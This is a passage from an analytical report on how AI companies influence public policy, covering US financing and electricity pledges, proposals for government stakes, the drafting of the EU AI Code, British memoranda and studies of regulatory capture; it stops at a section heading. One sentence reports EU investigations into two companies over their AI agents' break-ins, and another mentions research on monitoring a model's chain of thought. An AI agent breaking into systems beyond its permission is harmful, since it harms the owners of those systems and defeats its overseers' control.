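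On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested in an interview that the government could provide a "backstop" to allow the financing of data-centre chips. Asked if she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she said, "Exactly." Late that day she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking one and that the word had "muddied the point", according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a bailout. He reasoned that the country had at least five major frontier companies and others would replace any that failed, The Blaze reported.

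Warren compared Altman's denial with what OpenAI had asked for in writing. In March 2025 the company had proposed "tax credits, loans, and other vehicles" for companies building AI infrastructure. The October letter suggested grants, loans or loan guarantees for American manufacturers, including makers of the grid parts that data centres need. Altman's statement covered only OpenAI's own data centres, so it could be true even if the company wanted guarantees for its suppliers. He had discussed guarantees for chip factories with the government, according to CNA's *US officials eye government stakes in AI companies, NOTUS reports*. These would lower OpenAI's costs too, and taxpayers could have to cover a factory's debts if OpenAI stopped buying chips.

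Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, thought the worry about a bailout was misplaced, because technology companies fail all the time and none is "too big to fail" the way a bank is. That is more reassuring about OpenAI than about the lenders financing its data centres.

Warren had also written to Sacks and another White House official on 18 November, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), asking whether they planned any guarantees and whom they had met. She wanted answers by 1 December, but Sacks had not replied by late January. In Bovens's terms, the committee could ask for an explanation but, with Warren's party in the minority, could do little if none came. That changes when Democrats take over the Senate in January 2027.

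### Who pays for the electricity

In March 2026, OpenAI, xAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. They promised to "build, bring, or buy" the power their data centres need and to pay for the necessary grid upgrades, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge*. They also promised to pay for this capacity whether or not they used it. Without that last promise, a utility that built a power station for a data centre that later closed might recover the cost from households.

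The pledge is not legally binding, as The Decoder's *Tech giants make non-binding White House pledge* notes. A speaker at the ceremony said the companies were "making themselves accountable to you, Mr. President", according to the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026). But presidents don't set electricity rates, a job that falls mostly to state and local regulators, as Semafor's *Big Tech pledges to cover AI data center power costs* (2026) pointed out.

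More than 200 companies had signed the pledge by July (Moon, 2026, *More than 200 companies sign Trump's 'pledge' to protect consumers*). In September the House voted 417–3 for a bill that would turn part of the pledge into a federal standard. Data centres of 100 megawatts or more would pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they require. States would have to consider the standard within two years but could reject it (Tom's Hardware, *House passes act to make AI data centers pay for grid upgrades*). The Senate has yet to pass the bill. Oregon already has a stricter law, which applies above 20 megawatts. It has raised data centres' electricity bills by 30 per cent and cut households' by 1.3 per cent.

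A binding 2026 Florida law requires large customers to bear their own full cost of service. In November, regulators rejected Duke Energy's first plan for complying with it, finding that Duke had not produced enough evidence that data centres would cover their costs, according to WUSF's *Regulators reject Duke's data center rate structure* (2026). By contrast, nobody has the power to reject a company's performance under the pledge. One weakness of the Florida law is that it lets local governments sign agreements that keep data-centre proposals secret for up to a year.

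### OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*

A month after signing the pledge, OpenAI published a much broader set of requests and offers in a 13-page paper from its global affairs team. OpenAI's introductory page for the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), argues that "incremental policy updates won't be enough" as superintelligence approaches. It presents the ideas as a starting point that others can challenge or choose among through the democratic process.

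Its best-known proposal is a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The fund would hold long-term investments in AI companies and other companies that adopt the technology, and pay the returns to citizens. The paper leaves open where the money would come from. Thubron's *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* reports that policymakers and AI companies are to work out together how to "seed" the fund. The source of the money matters because donated shares would cost AI companies' owners, while public borrowing would use taxpayers' money to buy those companies' shares.

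The paper also proposes shifting taxes from work to capital. Programmes such as Social Security depend heavily on taxes on wages, so their income would shrink if AI turned wages into profits. If, for example, wages were taxed at 30 per cent and profits at 20 per cent, a shift of $100 billion a year from wages to profits would reduce tax revenue by $10 billion a year. According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI suggests higher taxes on capital gains "at the top", corporate taxes on lasting returns from AI, taxes "related to automated labor", and incentives for companies that keep and retrain workers.

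These taxes would fall on different companies at different times. OpenAI did not expect a profit until 2030, according to projections Warren cites, so a tax on profits would hit established rivals such as Google first. Higher capital gains taxes would fall on OpenAI's own investors when they sold. A tax on automated labour could fall on AI developers or on the businesses that use their products, depending on how Congress wrote it.

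For the grid, the paper suggests investment credits, subsidies and lighter regulation of advanced power lines. This is in tension with the pledge, in which OpenAI had agreed to cover the cost of the upgrades its data centres need. A tax credit is technically compatible with the pledge because it leaves electricity bills alone, but households would still pay through their taxes. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, also points to a "Right to AI" proposal, which would have governments subsidise access for schools, libraries and poorer communities. Some of that subsidy would presumably go to AI companies as sales.

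OpenAI invited responses by email and offered research grants of up to $100,000, plus up to $1 million in credits for using its models. It closed the inbox on 9 June, after receiving more than 400 responses. Unlike a federal agency taking comments on a proposed rule, OpenAI doesn't have to answer any of them, and it also chooses which researchers to fund. The grants are for work that "builds on these and related policy ideas", wording that seems to favour people who want to develop the proposals over those who want to refute them.

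Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, called OpenAI "the most interested party in how this conversation turns out" but thought its paper deserved serious attention because governments had fallen behind. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, recalled hearing the same ideas at nine Senate forums in 2023 and 2024, and said there was still no way to carry them out. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment called the paper public relations that gave cover to "regulatory nihilism". Goldman (2026) reports all three responses in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*.

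Leicht suggested that OpenAI put its lobbying power behind the paper's ideas, and its record there is mixed. Two months later, it turned the paper's support for audits and incident reporting into a proposal for federal law. But Calvin pointed out that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political committee that campaigned against Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act.

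Salvaggio's strongest evidence comes from California's SB 1047, a vetoed bill that would have required outside audits and incident reports and created a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. OpenAI's paper endorses similar ideas, yet the company opposed the bill and lobbied Governor Newsom to veto it. Salvaggio allows that OpenAI may have objected to the details or to state regulation itself. The second explanation fits the company's later call for a single federal law, but fits less well with its support for an Illinois bill to limit developers' liability. OpenAI may still have objected to the details, as companies often do when lobbying, so endorsing a principle commits a company to little.

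### Anthropic's version

Anthropic published an economic framework in June 2026 whose measures expand as unemployment rises. At about 5 per cent unemployment, close to the current rate, Anthropic (2026) would give people investment accounts, partly funded with shares in AI companies. At about 10 per cent, it would expand unemployment insurance and support rules that slow the displacement of workers, if they applied to every firm. For unemployment above historical peaks, it lists possible taxes on capital gains, consumption or AI use, along with sovereign wealth funds and a basic income.

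Anthropic and OpenAI would have to pay a tax on AI use, measured for example by computing power, even before they made a profit, so in that respect Anthropic's list goes further against its own interests than OpenAI's. However, the tax belongs to the most extreme scenario, for which Anthropic says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies", and the company gives up little by supporting a tax it may never have to pay. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more direct at about the same time, calling on governments to tax AI companies to fund a basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026).

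Like OpenAI, Anthropic pays for research on its proposals. One priority of its fund is "building worker stakes in AI-driven growth", which is close to Anthropic's own plan for investment accounts. Anthropic says the fund aims to find out which measures work. Readers will be able to judge that claim by whether the company publishes results that count against its own framework.

### The government as shareholder

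Altman first suggested to Trump in early 2025 that the government hold shares in AI companies. NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* revealed talks on the idea in June 2026, reporting that companies would give up the shares voluntarily and that the returns might go to households. The following month, Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described a possible 5 per cent government stake in OpenAI, with other laboratories giving similar amounts. NOTUS reported that Anthropic was not in such talks, and Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* reported that Microsoft and Meta executives were unenthusiastic about the idea.

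The model for government stakes in AI companies is the 2025 Intel deal, in which the US government put $8.9 billion into the chip maker for about 9.9 per cent of its shares, without a board seat. By July 2026 Intel's share price had risen nearly 400 per cent. That deal used money from the 2022 chip law, whereas a deal with AI laboratories would probably need a new act of Congress. Asked this autumn about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, Trump said "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

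At the $1.25 trillion valuation reported in Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), 5 per cent of OpenAI is worth $62.5 billion, enough for a one-time payment of about $180 to each American. Making even that payment would require selling the shares, since OpenAI is unlikely to pay dividends soon.

The stake could do the public more harm by weakening regulation. Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, told NOTUS that the government would be "a shareholder and a regulator at the same time". Suppose delaying a risky model would cut OpenAI's value by 4 per cent. The government's shares would then lose $2.5 billion in value, 250 times the yearly budget of the office that tests frontier models. Conflict-of-interest law normally keeps an official who owns shares in a company out of such a decision, but the government can't recuse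 itself.

Governments already gain from company profits through taxes, so the conflict of interest is not entirely new. Owning shares strengthens it because the loss would be immediate, public and tied to one company. Giving the government shares in every laboratory would reduce favouritism between them but not leniency towards all of them. An Intel-style stake, without a board seat, would give the government a financial reason to be lenient with a company but no say in how it is run.

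Senator Sanders wants the government to be able to block AI company decisions that could harm Americans. His bill would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares, according to Fortune (2026). But the same 4 per cent fall in OpenAI's value would then cost the public fund $25 billion, so the government would have ten times as much to lose by using that power to block decisions.

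Governments can also put pressure on companies. Semafor suggested that the June export controls on Anthropic could become a step towards public ownership, since a company whose products need official approval may find it hard to refuse a request for shares. OpenAI, by contrast, has reason to offer shares to avoid an approval requirement. Altman raised the idea again while urging Congress to fund testing instead of requiring approval for models, according to The Next Web's *US officials have discussed taking government stakes in AI companies*. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to win favour.

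The government could reduce the conflict by changing how it holds the shares. Treasury Secretary Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts that the government opens for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. With individual accounts, the government would no longer own the shares, but millions of families would lose money whenever a regulator delayed a model. Trump seems to see this as an advantage. Semafor reported him saying that if Americans benefit from AI's success, "they're going to like it better". A fund that held shares across the whole economy would give citizens part of the gains from AI and leave the government with much less reason to protect any one developer. OpenAI's paper would allow such a fund, but a 5 per cent stake in OpenAI alone would not have the same effect.

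## How do the European Union and the United Kingdom involve AI companies?

The European Union has also asked AI companies to sign a voluntary code of practice, but the code is backed by a binding law. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the model and adopt a policy for respecting copyright. Providers of the most advanced models, which pose what the Act calls "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce that risk. The Act defines these duties broadly and leaves the detail to the code. Britain has relied instead on non-binding agreements with individual companies and on a public institute that tests their models.

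### Who wrote the EU Code

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these rules, chose thirteen outside experts as authors and appointed them chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. They had to be independent, which included having no financial interests, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening session online on 30 September 2024.

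The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025 and took comments on each. They delivered the final text on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline. In a closing message to participants, the EU AI Office counted more than 1,400 stakeholders, 18 meetings and 1,600 responses. By comparison, the White House accord took five days. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that some people who praised the EU process as inclusive still found its pace and the technical knowledge it required to be barriers.

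### Separate workshops for providers

Companies that build general-purpose models could attend the working groups like other participants, and they also had their own workshops with the chairs. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) justifies the separate workshops on the grounds that the Code is mainly addressed to these companies. The workshops followed Chatham House rules, so participants could share what they heard but not reveal who said it. The AI Office promised all participants high-level minutes.

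*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the Brussels campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, reported that those minutes never reached the other participants. It drew on lobby papers and interviews with insiders, some of them anonymous. The AI Office reportedly invited 15 American companies to the provider workshops, nearly half of the total. Everyone else submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. One participant said organisers told them then that only minor changes were possible.

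A Commission spokesperson replied that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had engaged "through the same channels", according to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025). This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcement, which described the workshops as an addition to the working groups. The Commission's original reason for the workshops is a better defence, since companies that must apply a rule are likely to notice where it will fail. Google made the opposite complaint to the Commission, that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. About 350 of the organisations were indeed not providers, but those organisations had much less chance to argue with the chairs.

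Neither defence explains why the minutes were missing. High-level minutes without speakers' names would have protected trade secrets while letting other participants see which objections they needed to answer.

The consultants who supported the drafting were another weak point. Insiders said the consultants reviewed or summarised some of the written comments. One of the three firms, Wavestone, won a Microsoft partner award in 2024 while supporting the AI Office. Another, the think tank CEPS, counts Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (2025) reports that the two campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest, but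 he wanted to know whether the firms had declared them. Independent chairs are less of a safeguard if consultants with industry clients summarise the comments for them.

### What changed between drafts

Corporate Europe Observatory compared the second and third drafts and found several duties that had become weaker.

| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
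| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that providers must assess | A risk "for potential consideration" |
| Data sets from third parties | Carry out "copyright due diligence" | Make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information |
| Output that infringes copyright | Prohibit such uses of the model | Make "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk |

Google and Microsoft had both used the same sentence to ask for discrimination to move to the optional list. The chairs may have had other reasons for moving it, but the shared wording suggests that the two competitors coordinated. The 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) warned that providers could now argue that they need not share information about optional risks they had not selected. A firm building a recruitment tool on another company's model might therefore never learn whether the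 provider had checked it for discrimination.

Publishing the drafts did more for accountability than any other feature of the process, because anyone could compare two versions and see which duties had changed. Tracing a change to the company that wanted it was harder. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper opposing the second draft, called the draft's rules "overly prescriptive" and became public through Germany's lobby register. The Google and Microsoft papers were confidential, and the public knows of them because the campaigners obtained copies.

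Comments on the third draft of the EU AI Code of Practice closed on 30 March 2025, and the chairs then finished the text in private. That June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, complained that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access in this final stage. The companies had strong bargaining power because signing was voluntary. One civil society participant told investigators that the Code would be "a joke" if providers refused to sign. The independent chairs could keep companies from writing the text, but they still had to write something companies would accept.

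The final version was weaker than the second draft but still substantial. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, counted 40 measures in it. The IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reported that Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, said lawmakers had secured important protections for fundamental rights and copyright, while providers "obtained important concessions". CSIS found that the EU rules cover more models, risks and harms than any American state law. They cover large-scale manipulation, which the state laws leave out.

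### What a signature means

Euronews (2025) reported that the first 26 signatories of the Code included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI. Anthropic is also on the Commission's list. Meta refused to sign, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

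Companies that refuse to sign the Code must still comply with the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that signatories can use the Code to show that they comply, and that the Commission will focus on checking whether they follow it. Companies that do not sign must show compliance another way, such as by comparing their own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information and for access to their models. Signatories may withdraw at any time, but the Act still binds them, whereas no such law backs the White House accord.

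The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for new models in August 2026 and will gain it for older models a year later (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, 200 times New York's highest fine. In early December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations into Anthropic and OpenAI over their agents' break-ins. Both companies signed the Code, so signing evidently does not exempt a company from investigation.

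The Commission has less control over the Code's wording. The Act requires providers to keep information on the energy their models consume, but the Code seems to excuse them in some circumstances. When a member of the European Parliament objected, the Commission answered that it could only judge the Code adequate or inadequate as a whole, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. The Commission and the member states' representatives had already found the Code adequate. The Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 8 October 2026 by encouraging the Commission to fulfil the Act's aims on energy data, but the Commission is free to ignore this request. Because the Commission can reject the Code but not correct it, it will probably tolerate small errors in the companies' favour.

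### Companies in the standards committees

The Code covers general-purpose models. For "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the details will come from technical standards. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are developing these standards through a joint committee, JTC 21. Once the Commission approves a standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers.

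In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members of the committee. It found that 55 per cent came from companies or consultancies and 9 per cent from civil society, according to Kroet's *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (2025). The European Commission responded with a questionnaire run inside JTC 21, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half. The two counts may be consistent, since some consultants may have called themselves independent. Outsiders can't check either count, because the membership list shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's affiliations.

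The Commission defended industry's central role, arguing that the work needs technical knowledge and that companies are the main users of the standards. The Commission has some control over the result. Seven officials follow the committee without a vote, and in February 2025 about a dozen reviewed all the drafts and found several problems. The Commission also refused to accept an existing international standard on AI management because it defines "risk" differently from the Act. Officials could see this only because the Commission employed people able to read the standard critically.

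On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration and judged the Commission's review of standards meaningful, but urged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency. A month earlier, the Commission had proposed new transparency duties for those bodies and stronger obligations to include small firms and civil society, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. Parliament and the member states still have to agree to the proposal. A published list of members and their employers would settle the argument over numbers without revealing any company's secrets.

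European standards take six years on average, and the Commission hopes to cut that to four. This slow pace helps the case that Google DeepMind and Anthropic made in September 2026. Borak (2026), in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*, reports their argument that fast-changing industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, could reduce cybersecurity risks and avoid a "race to the bottom". They also wanted more coordination on the pace of development. Industry can move faster than a standards committee, but the Code already draws on industry best practice, so a practice shared by the leading laboratories could become the benchmark for regulators before anyone else has commented on it. Governments were investigating AI hacking incidents at the time, which gave the companies a reason to offer standards of their own.

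### Britain's memoranda

The British technology department, DSIT, signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 to improve public services, support start-ups and explore AI's risks and opportunities, according to ITPro's *UK government strikes deal with OpenAI*. In July, the UK government and OpenAI agreed in their *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) to work together on security research, explore investment in data centres and look for uses of AI in taxpayer-funded services. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), signed in December, focuses more on science and on preparing the country for far more powerful AI.

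The government published these memoranda, so the public can read what each side says it intends. But they are voluntary, can't be enforced in court and don't need Parliament's approval, although MPs can question ministers about them. City AM's *Labour’s OpenAI deal lacks transparency* reports that supporters of the agreement with OpenAI respond that it gives the company no access to public data sets and that any later purchase must follow data protection law. That response doesn't address the period before a purchase, when a company's staff may be helping officials decide what the public sector needs. A published log of meetings and pilot projects would show more about that period than the memorandum does.

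DSIT also runs the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models and publishes findings about named companies' models. The institute is far better funded than CAISI, its American counterpart, and gives the government its own staff to check companies' claims independently. Its *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes two years of joint work on testing and a new agreement that adds shared data and joint publications. One subject of the collaboration is how to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

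Close collaboration is probably the quickest way for public researchers to learn how these models work. But the institute studies Google DeepMind's models while publishing papers with the company's researchers, and it belongs to a department that wants the company's help with economic growth. The institute announced its change of name from "Safety" to "Security" at the same time as the Anthropic memorandum (Meyer, 2025, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*). Nothing suggests that Anthropic asked for the change, but the timing shows how closely the department's commercial and safety work are linked. Unlike the EU's AI Office, the institute cannot fine companies or compel them to give it access to their models.

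## How can one tell whether companies have bent a policy?

The White House cut its review of new models from 90 days to 30 after companies complained. The chairs of the EU's Code moved discrimination to an optional list after Google and Microsoft asked for the change. Critics call changes like these regulatory capture, meaning that an industry's own actions have turned regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's. But officials also change drafts because a complaint is right, and outsiders cannot easily tell which has happened.

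### From Stigler to a stricter test

The economist George Stigler gave capture theory its best-known form in 1971. He argued that an industry generally acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) explains this with the economist Mancur Olson's idea that small groups with a lot at stake organise better than large groups whose members each have little at stake. A licensing rule worth $100 million to each of five firms may cost each American about $1.50, so the firms will hire lobbyists and almost nobody else will notice.

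Stigler also proposed detecting capture by finding out who gains from a policy and inferring its purpose from that. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that this method finds capture nearly everywhere. Every regulation moves money around, so somebody always gains. Compulsory audits of AI companies would enrich auditing firms, but that would not show that auditors had written the law.

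They set three requirements for anyone who claims that capture has occurred:

1. Give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could defeat.
2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Show that the industry meant to cause the move, and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

It is hard to show that an industry has captured its regulator. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways. He predicted that the commission would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". His letter is evidence only of what one lawyer expected, though scholars have quoted it ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss consider the Civil Aeronautics Board, the abolished airline regulator, perhaps the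 best American case of capture, but even there they find the evidence of industry's role open to question.

Capture also comes in degrees. Under weak capture, an industry makes a regulation less useful, but the public is still better off with it than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or replaced entirely. Suppose a testing rule would bring net benefits of $10 billion a year. If lobbying reduces that to $6 billion, capture is weak and the remedy is to repair the rule. If the rule's costs end up exceeding its benefits, capture is strong. Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulatory systems, perhaps all, suffer from weak capture, and that strong capture is far less common.

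The first requirement is the hardest to meet for AI. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggests taking the public interest from statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. That works for drugs or aircraft, but no federal statute governs frontier AI, and experts don't agree on what such a statute should aim for. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked specialists for the goals of AI regulation, and the specialists named fourteen. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, far more than any other goal.

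### Money, information and admiration

In material capture, the most familiar kind, officials favour an industry because it offers them donations or future jobs, or threatens to punish them.

In informational capture, companies influence policy by shaping what officials know. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described how well-resourced companies gain an advantage by submitting more technical material than an agency can absorb. AI companies seem to rely more on withholding information. In nine interviews, experts told Wei and colleagues that managing information was an important channel of influence. One example was OpenAI's decision to disclose less about GPT-4 than about earlier models. Only one expert mentioned overloading officials with information. Companies can also steer a debate towards technical detail, where they have the advantage. A former congressional staffer compared this to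 arguing with the military about strategy using the military's own statistics.

Cultural capture, which James Kwak described in financial regulation, happens when officials come to see things as the industry does because they identify with its people, move in the same circles or admire its success. It can happen without money or secrets. In seven interviews, experts said that status was giving AI companies influence, partly because politicians like to be seen with a "cool tech CEO". None suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry the way Kwak thought financial regulators had identified with banks.

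Carpenter and Moss's test requires intent, so it is poor at detecting cultural capture. An official who admires a company's founder may weaken a rule without being asked. Carpenter and Moss accept that their test may miss some capture, because they think people overlook capture far less often than they claim it too readily.

### What the studies found

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts in government, research and advocacy, none of whom then worked for a company developing general-purpose models. Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13 and influence over academic research in 10. Most interviewees did not think that American policy on general-purpose AI had been captured, though many worried about how much influence industry had. The study predates all the state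 frontier laws, and it records what informed people believed, which may differ from what companies achieved.

Most of the interviewees worried that industry would get weak rules or none, a different outcome from the one Stigler had in mind. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought the idea made no sense when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

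Research on ordinary federal rules comes closer to measuring effects. Early studies of public comments on proposed rules found little sign that business had disproportionate influence. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, 2006) challenged this. According to *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), that paper and related studies found that agencies respond to comments and that businesses have an outsized effect on final rules. But Alexander Love's 2026 analysis of 854 rules found that agencies made no change to the binding text about two-thirds of the times they cited a comment. They often cited well-resourced groups only to reject their arguments, which Love explains as a way to build a record that will stand up in court.

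These studies can show that business gets more of what it asks for, but that alone doesn't establish capture, because a business that knows its trade may make better suggestions.

Tran and colleagues looked for informational capture in AI policy. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information and counted the sources each comment cited. Businesses were the largest group of commenters, but in comments of equal length, universities, advocacy groups, trade associations and government bodies cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. The study therefore found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone.

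The study covers only public comments. These are the most visible channel, where rivals and critics can check every claim, so a company has little reason to put its most useful information there. Citations are also an imperfect measure of informational advantage. A company that tells an agency how its unreleased model behaves has nothing published to cite, yet it may be giving the agency the only evidence there is. The researchers acknowledge that they could not measure whether any comment changed a decision. They also left out more than 10,000 short comments, mostly from individuals, so the study cannot show how officials weigh ordinary people's views against those of organisations.

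Congressional hearings can show cultural influence. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, about 15 hours of testimony. Three ideas recurred, namely that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must lead it. Senators often repeated these ideas without the qualifications. At the first hearing, Sam Altman said that OpenAI's tools might one day help to cure cancer, but that its current systems could not. At the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

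Leach's paper carefully documents who said what, but its method cannot distinguish persuasion from capture. Senators could have picked up the same ideas from newspapers, and a forecast from an interested party can still be right. The witness count is also questionable. Leach says that industry supplied ten of sixteen participants, but elsewhere counts 21 people who testified, and ten of 21 is just under half. The witness table lists Yoshua Bengio under both academia and the technology industry, although he had signed a public letter calling for a pause in AI development.

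*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study, but it claims the least about effects. It lists 27 mechanisms that can enable capture and identifies 249 instances in 100 news articles. Of the 25 articles chosen because they dealt with capture, 40 per cent mentioned lobbying, compared with 3 per cent of the 75 sampled from Reuters. The totals therefore depend heavily on the choice of articles. Two people coded each article, and before they discussed their answers, they had no mechanism in common for 35 of the 100.

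The paper's list includes "government adopting industry framing", which would cover an official who had listened to a company and agreed with it for good reasons. The paper states that it does not measure how much capture occurs, and its list is better used to decide where to look for capture.

### Lobbyists and campaign money

Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 per cent between 2022 and 2023. Industry had hired 85 per cent of them. In Brussels, 77 per cent of the registered meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023 were with industry. These figures date from the start of the current debate, and they measure effort better than influence. Counting lobbyists also misses some of the contacts that matter most, such as the calls Trump reportedly took the night before he cancelled the signing in May.

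The promise of campaign money can influence politicians before anyone spends it. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. One expert told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials took this to mean that the firm opposed any regulation of general-purpose AI. Individual donors can matter as much as firms. Birhane and colleagues report that Elon Musk gave $250 million to groups supporting Trump before the 2024 election.

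In April 2026 Leading the Future, the industry campaign group that opposed Alex Bores, endorsed five House Democrats. Chalfant (2026) reported this in *Debatable* as a sign that the group planned to spend on both parties. That plan looks prudent now that Democrats have won both chambers. It also fits the theory that lobbyists mostly help politicians who already agree with them, since a group that wants light regulation can find sympathetic candidates in either party.

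Election results in races where such a group spends money are poor evidence for or against capture. A member who wins with the group's money may already have shared its views, and one who wins despite its opposition may still vote more cautiously to avoid another expensive race. A better test would compare members' positions before and after the group spent money for or against them, with similar members it had ignored as controls.

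### Moving between government and the laboratories

Staff move in both directions between government and AI companies. Birhane and colleagues found ten prominent cases in their articles: six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the ten cases, an official held a stake in a company while in office.

Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs, became a shareholder in the AI company Mistral and an adviser to it. Two of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed raised his case independently. He had been known in government as a critic of the technology industry, but he then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some requirements. In the United States, a top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives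 at Schumer's first AI forum.

Neither case proves that anyone traded a decision for a job. O changed his position after he left office, so his case shows how valuable a former minister's contacts are to a company, which is a different problem from a minister being lenient with a future employer. Microsoft might have had two seats anyway. To show material capture, an investigator would need to know when the job discussions began and what the official decided afterwards.

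One expert predicted that whoever wrote the first AI rules would be highly sought after by industry. Even before any company makes an offer, that prospect could make officials lenient, but it could also lead them to write complicated rules that only they can explain.

The opposite movement, from laboratories into government, is harder to judge because government needs the skills these people bring. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Chalfant that officials are so far behind that they often don't know what to ask. He also thought the revolving door had damaged the public trust that cooperation with industry depends on. Both points are persuasive, but they conflict. Barring former laboratory staff from a testing office would protect its independence but make it rely more on what the laboratories tell it.

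Companies also fund some technical positions in government. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that extra technical expertise made offices less likely to propose the most extreme regulation. Technical staff may spot unworkable ideas, or they may share the industry's assumptions, and either would lead to much the same proposals.

### Testing the change from 90 days to 30

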